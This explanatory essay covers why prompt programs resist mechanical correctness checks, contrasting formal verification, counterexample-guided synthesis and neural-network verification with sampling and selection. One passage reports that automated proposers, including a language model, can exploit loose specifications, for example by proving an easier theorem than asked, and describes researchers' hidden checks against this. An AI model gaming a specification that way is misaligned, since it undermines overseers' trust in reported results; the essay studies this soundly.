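# Why prompt programs resist mechanical correctness checks, and how sampling and selection stand in for verification

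## What is a prompt program, and what counts as correct?

A prompt program is an instruction in ordinary language that software sends to a language model each time a new input arrives. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video-meeting service that sends a model the transcript of a call and gets back one attendee's tasks and deadlines. A machine can check whether many programs in a formal language are correct, but it can't do this for prompt programs. Their developers mostly generate several outputs, pick one, and test on examples instead.

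Some tasks allow either approach. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a string of characters is a valid phone number. One developer might write a regular expression, a formal pattern for matching text. The pattern `[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{4}`, applied to the whole string, accepts only three digits, a hyphen, three digits, a hyphen and four digits. Another developer might write the prompt "Answer yes if this string is a valid phone number and no if it is not", and have the software paste in whatever the user typed.

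The regular expression is a symbolic program because an interpreter for a formal language executes it when people use it, whereas the instruction is a prompt program because a language model executes it. If a developer asks a model to write the regular expression and then ships that expression, the program is still symbolic, because the model plays no part in running it. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a language model wrote all 700 symbolic programs as well as all 700 prompt programs. *Software engineering of prompts*, a blog post by Reiter, a researcher who builds text-generating systems, draws the same line between having a model do a task and having it write code that does the task. A single chat with a model about one error message is not a prompt program under the definition that Liang and colleagues use, because it takes no variable inputs and does not run inside a larger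 application.

The words of the prompt are only part of the program. Zheng and colleagues also count the choice of model and settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each output. Reiter points out that a Python program should give the same results wherever and whenever it runs, whereas a prompt gives different results on different models, and sometimes on the same model at different times. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this if the vendor updates the model without telling users. So a test result is valid only for the prompt, model and settings that were tested.

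### Performance on a task

Zheng and colleagues measure a program's performance on a task, which they define as a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right output. In the phone-number task, x is a string and y is yes or no. The performance of a program f, written θ, is the probability that f(x) = y for a pair drawn from the task. They estimated θ by running each program on about 100 such pairs and taking the share it got right.

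A program's score depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. A program that always answers no would score close to 100% on random strings of keyboard characters, because hardly any of them would be phone numbers, but it would be useless on the strings that people type into a form. Even a program with θ = 1 can be wrong on inputs that the task never produces, because those inputs do not count.

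A prompt program can answer the same input correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so each input has its own probability of success, s, and θ is the average of s over inputs. A prompt program with θ = 0.9 might be right nine times in ten on every input, or it might always be right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest. Asking again helps in the first case, but in the second it does nothing for the inputs that the program always gets wrong.

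### Program correctness and output correctness

A guarantee could be about program correctness or output correctness, and people often confuse the two. Program correctness means that a program gives the right output on all inputs, while output correctness means that a single output is right for the input that produced it.

The *Communications of the ACM* article *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* uses sorting to show that checking one output takes far less work than proving a program correct. A proof must show that the program sorts every list it could receive. To check a single run, we only need to confirm that the output is in nondecreasing order, which takes one pass, and that it contains the same items as the input. The program can make the second condition easy to check by also returning a certificate that records the input position of each output item. For the input 30,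 10, 20 and the output 10, 20, 30, the certificate is 2, 3, 1. A short validator confirms that the certificate uses each position once and that the items match. If these checks and the order check pass, the output is right, even if the program has a bug that will scramble the next list. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) calls this correctness of a single output "instance correctness."

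For symbolic programs, a mechanical check can often settle program correctness itself. An algorithm can decide, for instance, whether two plain regular expressions accept exactly the same strings. A developer with a trusted reference pattern can therefore verify a new one against every possible input without trying any of them. (Not all code is so obliging: Turing showed that no general method can decide even whether a program will halt on a given input.)

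Voting and scoring, the usual remedies for unreliable prompts, work only on outputs. Self-consistency samples several lines of reasoning for one input and returns the most common final answer; best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. Neither method examines what the prompt does on other inputs. Even for the one input, they provide only agreement or a high score, whereas the sorting certificate proves that the output is correct. Wrapping a prompt in a vote in effect creates a new program with its own θ, and whether that program is correct on all inputs is still an open question.

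### Specifications, checkers and verifiers that err

All of this assumes that someone has said what the right output is. A specification is a statement of what counts as a correct output or program, and it is formal if a machine can evaluate it. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify a result. The single line "solve x³ − x = 0" serves as both, since anyone can check a proposed x by substituting it into the equation.

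Requests in natural language are rarely that complete. In an example from Stoica and colleagues, a user wants the driving time from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but leaves out some of the details, and the model returns the flight time from Venice in Italy to Paris in France. The answer is reasonable given her wording, but it isn't what she wanted. "Valid phone number" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether a country code is allowed. The regular expression above rejects every number with a country code because its author decided the matter in advance, perhaps wrongly. With the instruction, the outcome depends on the model and may change from one run to the next. Correctness is always relative to a specification, and a program can fully meet a formal specification that fails to capture what the developer wanted.

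A checker is a deterministic procedure that accepts a candidate only if it meets a formal specification. The standard example is a proof checker, which tests each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracle verifiers, meaning that any proof that passes is correct. But a checker is also software and can have bugs. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* reports one in a checker from LEDA, a library of algorithms. The checker was supposed to validate a matching, a set of graph edges in which no two share an endpoint, but it never confirmed that the edges belonged to the graph.

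Outside mathematics and a few similar domains, developers usually have an imperfect verifier, which is a test suite, model or score that judges candidates but can accept a wrong one (a false positive). Suppose the tests for a phone-number program consist of five well-formed numbers it should accept and the word "hello", which it should reject. A pattern that accepts any twelve characters passes all six tests but also accepts "hello, world".

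Stroebl and colleagues regard the opposite error, rejecting a right candidate, as less of a problem, since one can keep sampling until a right candidate passes. More sampling does not help against false positives, because a propose-and-reject loop generates candidates until one passes a check, and with an imperfect verifier it will stop at a false positive as readily as at a right answer. Stroebl and colleagues also distinguish ranking from verification. A ranker puts candidates in order, so one comes first even when all are wrong, while a verifier judges each candidate separately and can reject them all.

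### Coverage and selection

Suppose a developer draws n samples from a model on the same input. Coverage, which benchmark papers usually call pass@n, is the probability that at least one of the samples is correct. If each is correct with probability s, independently of the others, then all n miss with probability (1 − s)^n, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − s)^n.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example in which the formula overestimates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, has an average solve rate of 27% per try on problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. With s = 0.27 and n = 10, the formula gives a coverage of 96%, but the solve rates that Iyengar measured for each problem give 61%.

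The formula holds for each problem separately, and the error comes from using an average s. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. Ten tries at one of those rarely help, and extra tries at an easy problem are wasted because an early one was already right. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) therefore applies the formula to each problem before averaging, so coverage over a set of problems is 1 − E[(1 − s)^n], where E is the average over problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for two or more samples, the formula with an average s gives an upper bound on coverage, which real coverage reaches only when every problem is equally hard.

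Even an accurate coverage figure does not show how often users receive a correct answer, because the system must also select which sample to return. In the phone-number task, a coin that answers yes or no at random will produce the right answer at least once in ten flips 99.9% of the time. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the probability that the system selects it given that it exists. For the coin, the first probability is nearly 1, but the second is about one half if the system picks a flip at random. With a checker that recognised correct outputs, the system could select one whenever it existed, and the success rate would equal coverage. Bay and Yearick point out that most deployed systems have no such checker.

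### How developers work in practice

Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 45 minutes each about the prompt program they had written most recently. The median participant had 8.5 years of programming experience and had written ten prompt programs. The developers described a process of trial and error. They would start with a basic instruction, run it, read the outputs, form a hunch about the model's behaviour, and add a rule to the prompt to fix whatever had gone wrong. Eleven of the 20 said they were not always confident in their hunches, and some of the hunches contradicted each other. Nine participants put worked examples into their prompts to get better results, while three thought the model stuck too closely to examples.

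Participants found prompts hard to debug. A programmer debugging Python can halt the program at a chosen line and inspect its state. Participants had no equivalent for a prompt, and six of them resorted to trying changes more or less at random. When a developer added new requirements, the model sometimes stopped following old ones. One participant's team had to rewrite many of its prompts after a minor change of model version "broke almost everything".

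Participants tested mostly by reading outputs. Existing benchmarks rarely fitted their tasks, so most assembled their own examples, and 13 judged outputs by eye. One tested a voice-memo summariser by talking to his phone for ten minutes and checking whether the summary made sense. Another ran three or four cases by hand and then 50 to 100 automatically. Some used a second model to grade the outputs, which is an imperfect verifier in the sense above. One of these participants estimated that the grader was wrong about roughly one in ten failing tests.

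The study interviewed only twenty people, recruited through the researchers' own networks and open-source communities, so it cannot show how common each habit is. Models have also changed since the interviews, which *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) dates to between February and August 2024. The original researchers expected prompts to become less fragile as models improved, but still to need testing. The follow-up added a survey of 50 developers in 2025. Among those who rated the item, 90% said they often or always need to know how representative their test examples are. None of the 72 tools that the researchers reviewed, in a search they extended in October 2026, provided this information. Representativeness matters because θ is defined only relative to a distribution of inputs. If the test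 examples differ from what users send, the score estimates performance on a different task.

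## How does a mechanical checker certify ordinary code?

To check a program, a machine needs a formal grammar that defines which strings of symbols count as programs. It also needs a defined meaning for every construct in the grammar, so that each program has one result for each input, and a specification that the machine can evaluate. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, illustrates this with the problem of finding a function f that returns the larger of two integers.

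Their grammar allows expressions made from the inputs x and y, the constants 0 and 1, addition, subtraction, comparisons and if-then-else. The meanings come from linear integer arithmetic, a standard theory that fixes what symbols such as + and ≤ do. The specification is a formula that must hold for all integers x and y:

f(x, y) ≥ x, and f(x, y) ≥ y, and (f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y).

A machine checks a candidate by substituting it for f. With x + y as the candidate, the last part of the formula becomes "x + y = x or x + y = y". This is false when x and y are both 1, so the candidate is wrong. The check does not depend on who or what wrote the candidate, or on whether it looks sensible.

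### What an acceptance guarantees

Developers use several kinds of mechanical check, and x + y would pass some of them. A type checker confirms that each operation receives the right kind of value. It would reject adding an integer to a list, but it accepts x + y as a maximum function because the expression takes two integers and returns an integer. It doesn't check which integer the expression returns.

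A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a program should return the maximum of x and y, and the tests use the pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). A program that returns x + y passes, because the sum equals the maximum for all three. Passing guarantees correct output only for those pairs. A test can also check the wrong thing. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* that running `import numpy` is an unreliable test of whether a machine has the Python package numpy, because the command also succeeds if the current folder contains a file named numpy.py.

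A constraint solver can check a candidate on every input at once, even when there are infinitely many. The usual kind, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, determines whether a logical formula is true in a theory such as linear integer arithmetic. To check a candidate, it searches for values of x and y that break the specification. For the candidate x + y, it finds x = 1, y = 1. If a candidate is correct, the solver reasons about the formula to prove that no such values exist, instead of trying integers one at a time.

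Solvers often cannot settle claims that need induction, such as claims about lists of any length. For these, people use a proof assistant such as Coq or Lean, which checks a proof written by a person or a program. The guarantee is whatever the theorem states, which can be a strong property. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a Coq proof that compiling a program preserves its meaning.

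### Searching with counterexamples

A checker can also help find a correct program, meaning one that works for all inputs. Trying every candidate on every input is hopeless. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, mentions problems with up to 2¹²⁸ possible inputs and more than 2³⁰⁰ possible programs.

In sketching, a programmer writes the outline of a program and leaves holes for a tool to fill with the details. Solar-Lezama's smallest example contains the line `y = x * ??` and the assertion `y == x + x`. The tool has to replace `??` with a constant that makes the assertion true for every x, and it finds 2.

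The method behind this, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, relies on an observation about most sketches: a small set of inputs covers all the corner cases, so only a correct program gets all of them right. Nobody has to know those inputs in advance, because the method collects them as it runs:

1. A learner proposes a candidate that is right on every input collected so far. At the start there may be no inputs, in which case any candidate will do.
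2. A checker searches for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification.
3. If no such input exists, the candidate is correct and the search ends.
4. Otherwise the bad input, called a counterexample, joins the collection, and the learner proposes again.

The search ends in failure if no candidate in the grammar is right on all the collected inputs, because then none can be right on all inputs.

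The method often needs few rounds. For one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, Solar-Lezama's tool found the values of more than 1,024 constants, each 32 bits long, after examining only 600 candidates. He notes, however, that some sketches could require the method to try every possible input.

### A worked case: the maximum of two integers

Alur and colleagues ran this loop on the maximum function, with an SMT solver as the checker. Their learner tries expressions from shortest to longest.

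| Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate's output | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

The learner proposes the constant 1 because at that stage it has only two inputs, and the larger number is 1 in both. The next counterexample rules it out. The learner tries about 200 expressions in total, but only four wrong ones reach the solver, because the learner can discard any expression that fails on a collected input. Testing an expression on those inputs takes much less computation than using the solver to check it for all integers.

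The final candidate is easy to prove correct by hand. If x ≤ y, it returns y, which is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. If x > y, it returns x, and the same three conditions hold. Those two cases cover every pair of integers.

The four counterexamples also show that the conditional is necessary. Suppose the grammar allowed only linear expressions ax + by + c. The input (0, 0) forces c = 0, (1, 0) forces a = 1, and (0, 1) forces b = 1. The expression must then be x + y, which is wrong at (1, 1). Alur, Singh, Fisman and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Search-based Program Synthesis*, use the same example to show how the choice of grammar can make a problem unsolvable.

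### Why a bad proposer costs time but not correctness

A checker is sound if every program it accepts meets the specification. A propose-and-reject loop returns only programs that its checker has accepted, so if the checker is sound, every program the loop returns is correct. This holds for any source of candidates, from a careful engineer to a random generator.

If the checker accepts every correct program and rejects every incorrect one, the quality of the proposer affects only how long the loop takes. When each proposal is correct with probability s, independently of the others, the loop needs 1/s proposals on average. A proposer that is right once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand proposals, but the program that passes is as trustworthy as one that passed on the first try. With an imperfect checker, the proposer's quality also affects how trustworthy the result is, because the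 loop may stop at a false positive.

Alur and colleagues tested a random proposer long before language models could propose code. It starts from a random expression and repeatedly changes a random part, always keeping a change that does at least as well on the collected examples and sometimes keeping a worse one. The enumerating learner beat it on all but two of their benchmarks. But both learners sent their candidates to the same kind of solver, so the random one was slower but no less safe.

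### Language models as proposers

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, put language models in this role and compared them with specialised symbolic tools on four kinds of problem. The first is to produce a controller, a finite-state machine that reacts to inputs and must satisfy rules about what happens over time. The second is to build an expression from a grammar, such as an expression for the maximum function. The other two are to fill holes in protocols for distributed computer systems and in recursive functions.

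The symbolic tools and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had ten minutes per problem (fifteen for recursive functions). Qwen kept proposing candidates until one passed or time ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, within the same time limit. The table shows how many problems each solved.

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | Qwen, repeated tries | GPT-5, one try |
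|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 433 | 396 | 50 | 229 |
| Expressions from a grammar | 148 | 137 | 96 | 143 |
| Distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 39 | 41 |

For controllers, the table gives each model's result in the better of two output formats. The symbolic tool's 396 includes 42 controllers that a separate checker could not finish verifying within ten minutes, though the tool's own method guarantees they are correct.

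GPT-5 nearly matched or beat the symbolic tools on every kind of problem except controllers. It was slower, even on more powerful hardware. Its successful runs on grammar problems took 29 seconds on average, against under 2 for the symbolic tool. The two approaches also solved different problems. GPT-5 solved ten grammar problems that the symbolic tool missed, and only one of the 148 went unsolved by every method. Egolf and colleagues suggest running the two approaches in parallel. Both models tested predate the best ones of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

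A checker can identify correct answers even when a model is usually wrong, as Qwen's results on protocols show. Of the model's 16,824 answers, 16,722 (over 99%) failed. The checker found counterexamples to 11,628 answers, and another 5,063 broke the rules of the grammar. The 102 answers that passed, one for each solved problem, met the specification.

Safe sampling is not always productive, however, because more time does not help if the proposer keeps returning the same wrong candidates. Egolf and colleagues repeated the same prompt without telling Qwen what had gone wrong, so only 7,326 of its protocol answers were distinct. For one recursive function, Qwen gave 516 answers, of which only two were distinct.

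A checker can reduce this waste by checking programs before they are finished. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) had a model write programs piece by piece in Coq and in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. If the verifier rejects the beginning of a program, no continuation can fix it, so the search abandons that branch. On 15 problem versions, this raised the success rate within a limit of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces) by about 30 percentage points over sampling whole programs.

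The same arrangement now supports research mathematics. A polyhedron is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the number of edges one may need to follow to get from one corner to another. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions is always at most n − d. Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded the bound by only about 5%. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that some polynomial in n and d always bounds the diameter.

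*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in a paper the company posted on November 24, 2026, and that Lean checked the proofs. Readers can trust a theorem that Lean has accepted without trusting the model or following all 57 pages, but they still need to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the intended conjecture.

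A checker's acceptance also covers only the statements someone has formalised. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a case from December 2026. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture rules out any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. OpenAI's six papers also claim that infinitely many exist, which does not follow from the existence of one. Many of OpenAI's other results have no Lean proof, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of them, includes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

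### What checkers cannot decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no mechanical checker can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it computes the maximum of two numbers x and y. Given any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, throws away the result, and then returns the larger of x and y. Q computes the maximum if P halts, but never returns anything if P runs forever. A procedure that could always tell whether a program computes the maximum could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

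A checker is complete if it accepts every program that meets the specification. No checker for a general-purpose language can be sound, complete and certain to finish all at once, but Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from certifying a particular program.

One solution is to restrict the language. The expressions in the maximum example contain no loops, and known procedures can decide any formula of linear integer arithmetic, so the checker can always reach the right answer. Another is to restrict the inputs. Solar-Lezama's tool guarantees that a program is correct only for inputs up to a chosen size. Egolf and colleagues checked protocols only for fixed settings, such as a particular number of computers, so a protocol that passed might still fail on a larger network.

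Some checkers are unsound. For recursive functions, Egolf and colleagues used a tool that looks for counterexamples and accepts a program if it finds none, which makes it an imperfect verifier in the terms used here. They relied on it because two of them had used it on the same problems in earlier work, then proved by hand that all the resulting programs were correct. This is some reassurance, but those programs came from the symbolic tool, and a language model might make different mistakes.

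Other checkers give up completeness, so they reject some correct programs. Mukherjee and Delaware (2024), in *Towards Automated Verification of LLM-Synthesized C Programs*, have a model write C code, which a verifier then tries to prove correct. When the verifier can't complete a proof, a person has to work out whether the program is wrong or the proof is too hard for the tool. To make proofs easier, the system forbids loops and new helper functions. This rules out many correct programs, including one of their own that swaps two values using a helper function.

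A checker may take too long even when it can decide the question in principle. After a fresh ten minutes of checking, 41 of GPT-5's controllers still had no result. Egolf and colleagues counted them as failures, though some may have been correct.

### When the specification is wrong

A sound checker certifies only that a program meets its specification. Suppose the maximum specification lacked its last condition and required only that the result be at least x and at least y. The formula would still look like a description of the maximum, but a program that returns the maximum plus one would pass. *Search-based Program Synthesis* gives a similarly loose specification, which the same program satisfies.

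Automated proposers are good at finding such gaps. A controller that reaches a dead end and stops can trivially satisfy rules about its later steps, since it has none, so Egolf and colleagues set their checker to exclude such controllers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' model wrote both the theorem and the proof, so it could have proved something easier than they had asked for. They added a hidden second theorem whose proof works only if the model has proved the right theorem.

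Those safeguards work because the researchers knew exactly what they wanted and could write it down formally, which most users cannot do. Arnania and colleagues observe that writing a complete formal specification is often at least as hard as writing the program.

Councilman and colleagues built Astrogator, a system that checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers and other remote machines. Plain English requests for these programs can be ambiguous. For example, a request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, or copying it in either direction between that machine and the controller, the computer that runs Ansible. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six language models they tried wrote code that copied from the controller.

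In Astrogator, the user reads and confirms a formal query before the system checks any code. The query language resembles English, so a user who cannot program can read it. For example, the query `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"` specifies that both paths are remote. A hand-built knowledge base fills in technical details, such as the name of the numpy package on each operating system. The verifier then works out what changes the query and the program would each make to a machine, using placeholders for unknown facts, and compares the two sets of changes.

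The researchers tested the verifier, Astrogator, on 1,260 programs, ten from each of six models for each of 21 tasks. They judged 334 of the programs correct, mostly by running them on virtual machines. Astrogator accepted 277 of these and wrongly rejected 57, or 17%. It wrongly accepted 70 of the 926 incorrect programs, or 7.6%. Because incorrect programs far outnumbered correct ones, a fifth of the programs it accepted were wrong.

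Most of the false positives came from details the query didn't specify. In 49 of the 70 cases, the task was to copy a file within the remote machine, but the researchers explain that the programs copied it from the controller instead. The verifier accepted these programs because the result would be right if the controller had a file with the same contents. Astrogator lists such assumptions so that a user can reject them, but in this experiment the researchers accepted every program that passed, regardless of its assumptions.

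Many of the wrongly rejected programs did something valid that the knowledge base did not include. For one task, it included the line `LC_ALL=C` but not the equivalent `LC_ALL="C"`. The researchers expect that allowing several acceptable answers in the knowledge base would fix this.

The researchers wrote all 21 queries themselves, so the experiment did not test whether users can spot a wrong query. They expect language models to draft the queries in future. A user who approved a mistaken draft could then receive a program that the verifier had correctly checked against the wrong query.

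## Why can the same check not be run on a prompt?

The solver needed a grammar for programs, a fixed meaning for each construct and a specification it could evaluate to check the maximum function. A prompt has none of these. Any text is a valid prompt, the model determines its meaning at run time, and the specification, if the developer has written one, is usually also prose. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to natural language replacing the programming language and a language model replacing the machinery that runs the code.

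The programmer Keles goes further in a blog post, arguing that a prompt has no executable semantics because its effect depends on the context, the model, the temperature and the random number generator. This is true of the words alone, but a prompt program also includes the model and its settings, and it has an exact meaning once a developer fixes them. A language model is a long series of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, followed by a step that turns numbers into text. These steps are ordinary code, so a program could in principle analyze them. Some practical obstacles are engineering problems with known solutions, but better engineering would not remove the others.

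### Randomness from sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampler then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

The temperature, T, controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible probability. The sampler then draws "yes" 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches 100%, so at T = 0 software always takes the token with the highest score.

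If those were the scores for a valid phone number, the prompt program would wrongly reject it about one time in four at T = 1. But the randomness is deliberate, and a developer can make it repeatable without removing it. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a seeded sampler in SGLang, a program for running language models. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the same input and seed always produce the same output, even at temperatures above zero.

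### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, yet hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how computers add numbers. Floating-point arithmetic keeps only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Each addition can involve rounding, so the order of additions can change the result. On a real computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

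A model computes its scores by adding up long lists of products, and adding them in a different order can change a score slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this small difference can change which one ranks first.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the code that runs language models on a graphics processor (GPU) normally adds numbers in a fixed order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The finding contradicts a common explanation, which is that the GPU's parallel cores add their results in whatever order they finish.

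The server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the code may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, even though no information passes between the requests.

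To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so different wording does not by itself mean the model made a mistake.

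The company fixed this by rewriting the relevant GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 texts were identical. But the routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers in a separate test with a smaller model.

LMSYS built the routines into SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. In every test, SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same output in all 50 trials, while the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs. At its release in September 2025, the deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs. Different hardware or software versions can still produce different results.

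These experiments show that nondeterminism in language models is an engineering matter, although Chen and colleagues describe it as inherent. Developers who run an open model themselves can remove it if they accept the slowdown. Customers of a hosted service depend on the provider to remove it.

### What determinism leaves unsolved

A deterministic prompt program can still be wrong. If it accepts "hello, world" as a phone number once, it will do so every time. Determinism helps with testing because one run is enough to establish what the program does with a given input, but its behavior on untested inputs remains unknown.

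*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model, without looking inside it, may have to try every input before it can guarantee anything about all of them. Any input it skips might be the one that fails. Trying every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens. A proof therefore has to use knowledge of how the program works.

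With that knowledge, even a program that makes random choices can come with a proof. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to test whether a large number is prime, draws random numbers and uses each to look for evidence that the large number is not prime. Mathematicians have proved that, for any number that is not prime, each draw misses the evidence at most a quarter of the time, so twenty independent draws will all miss it less than once in a trillion tries.

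The proof works because number theory limits the share of draws that can make the test give a wrong answer. Nobody has a comparable theory of which outputs a language model will produce. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for rigorous limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs, but its review of earlier work describes adapting established rare-event methods to language models as an open challenge. When a procedure is random, a proof has to limit how often it is wrong instead of showing that it is always right. The harder problem is learning enough about the model to prove either.

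### Execution inside the weights

Proofs about ordinary code usually proceed step by step. In Tony Hoare's 1969 method, {Pre} C {Post} means that if the condition Pre holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Post holds afterwards. The proof that "if x ≤ y then y else x" returns the maximum was easy because each input has a name that refers to the same thing throughout.

A model turns a prompt into an output through billions of arithmetic operations, each as well defined as a line of Python. Anyone with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can stop the computation after any layer and read the intermediate values. But these values are long lists of numbers without labels such as "digits counted so far", and we lack a way to connect them to the task.

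Asking the model to write out its reasoning does not make the check possible. The steps are readable, but the model generates them the same way it generates the answer, and no rule guarantees that the answer follows from them.

Neural networks can be less opaque than this. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), language models write the weights of small networks directly from a specification, and a certificate states the inputs and arithmetic for which each network is exact. A large language model's weights instead come from training on text, so no design document records what each part is for.

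### How large a network can a machine verify?

Researchers have built tools that prove facts about trained networks without interpreting the intermediate values. As with the maximum function, the tools search for an input that breaks a stated property, and the property holds if none exists. The most common property is local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same answer for every small change to a particular input, such as to the pixels of an image.

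The simplest method tracks the range that each value in the network can take. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example that shows its weakness. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2. If the network then adds these two results, the method concludes that the total lies between −4 and 4. But b cancels out, so the total is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. The method never underestimates a range, so any property it proves holds, but over many layers the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

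More precise tools divide the problem into cases. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When a tool cannot determine whether a unit's input will be positive or negative, it checks both cases. Fifty such units could require 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion. Tools can often rule out most of these early, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and no known method is fast for all of them.

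Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are even harder to check. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified transformer that accepts or rejects texts of any length. They proved that deciding whether it accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, this means that the time needed can grow doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a transformer of size n. The shortest text that a small transformer accepts can also be doubly exponentially long. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is equally hard, whereas a developer can do this in practice for two plain regular expressions.

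*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) explains that almost every useful check on a transformer involves deciding whether it accepts any text at all. For instance, proving that a program never approves a malformed phone number means showing that no text is both malformed and approved. The theory is even less encouraging for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that these models can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them.

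These results about transformers assume texts of unlimited length. A real model has a maximum input length, so its possible inputs are finite, and a machine with enough time could check them all. The results also concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. They therefore don't establish what tools can do in practice.

The best evidence comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding a counterexample. It proved all 194 properties for one set of networks with up to 37 million parameters. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters.

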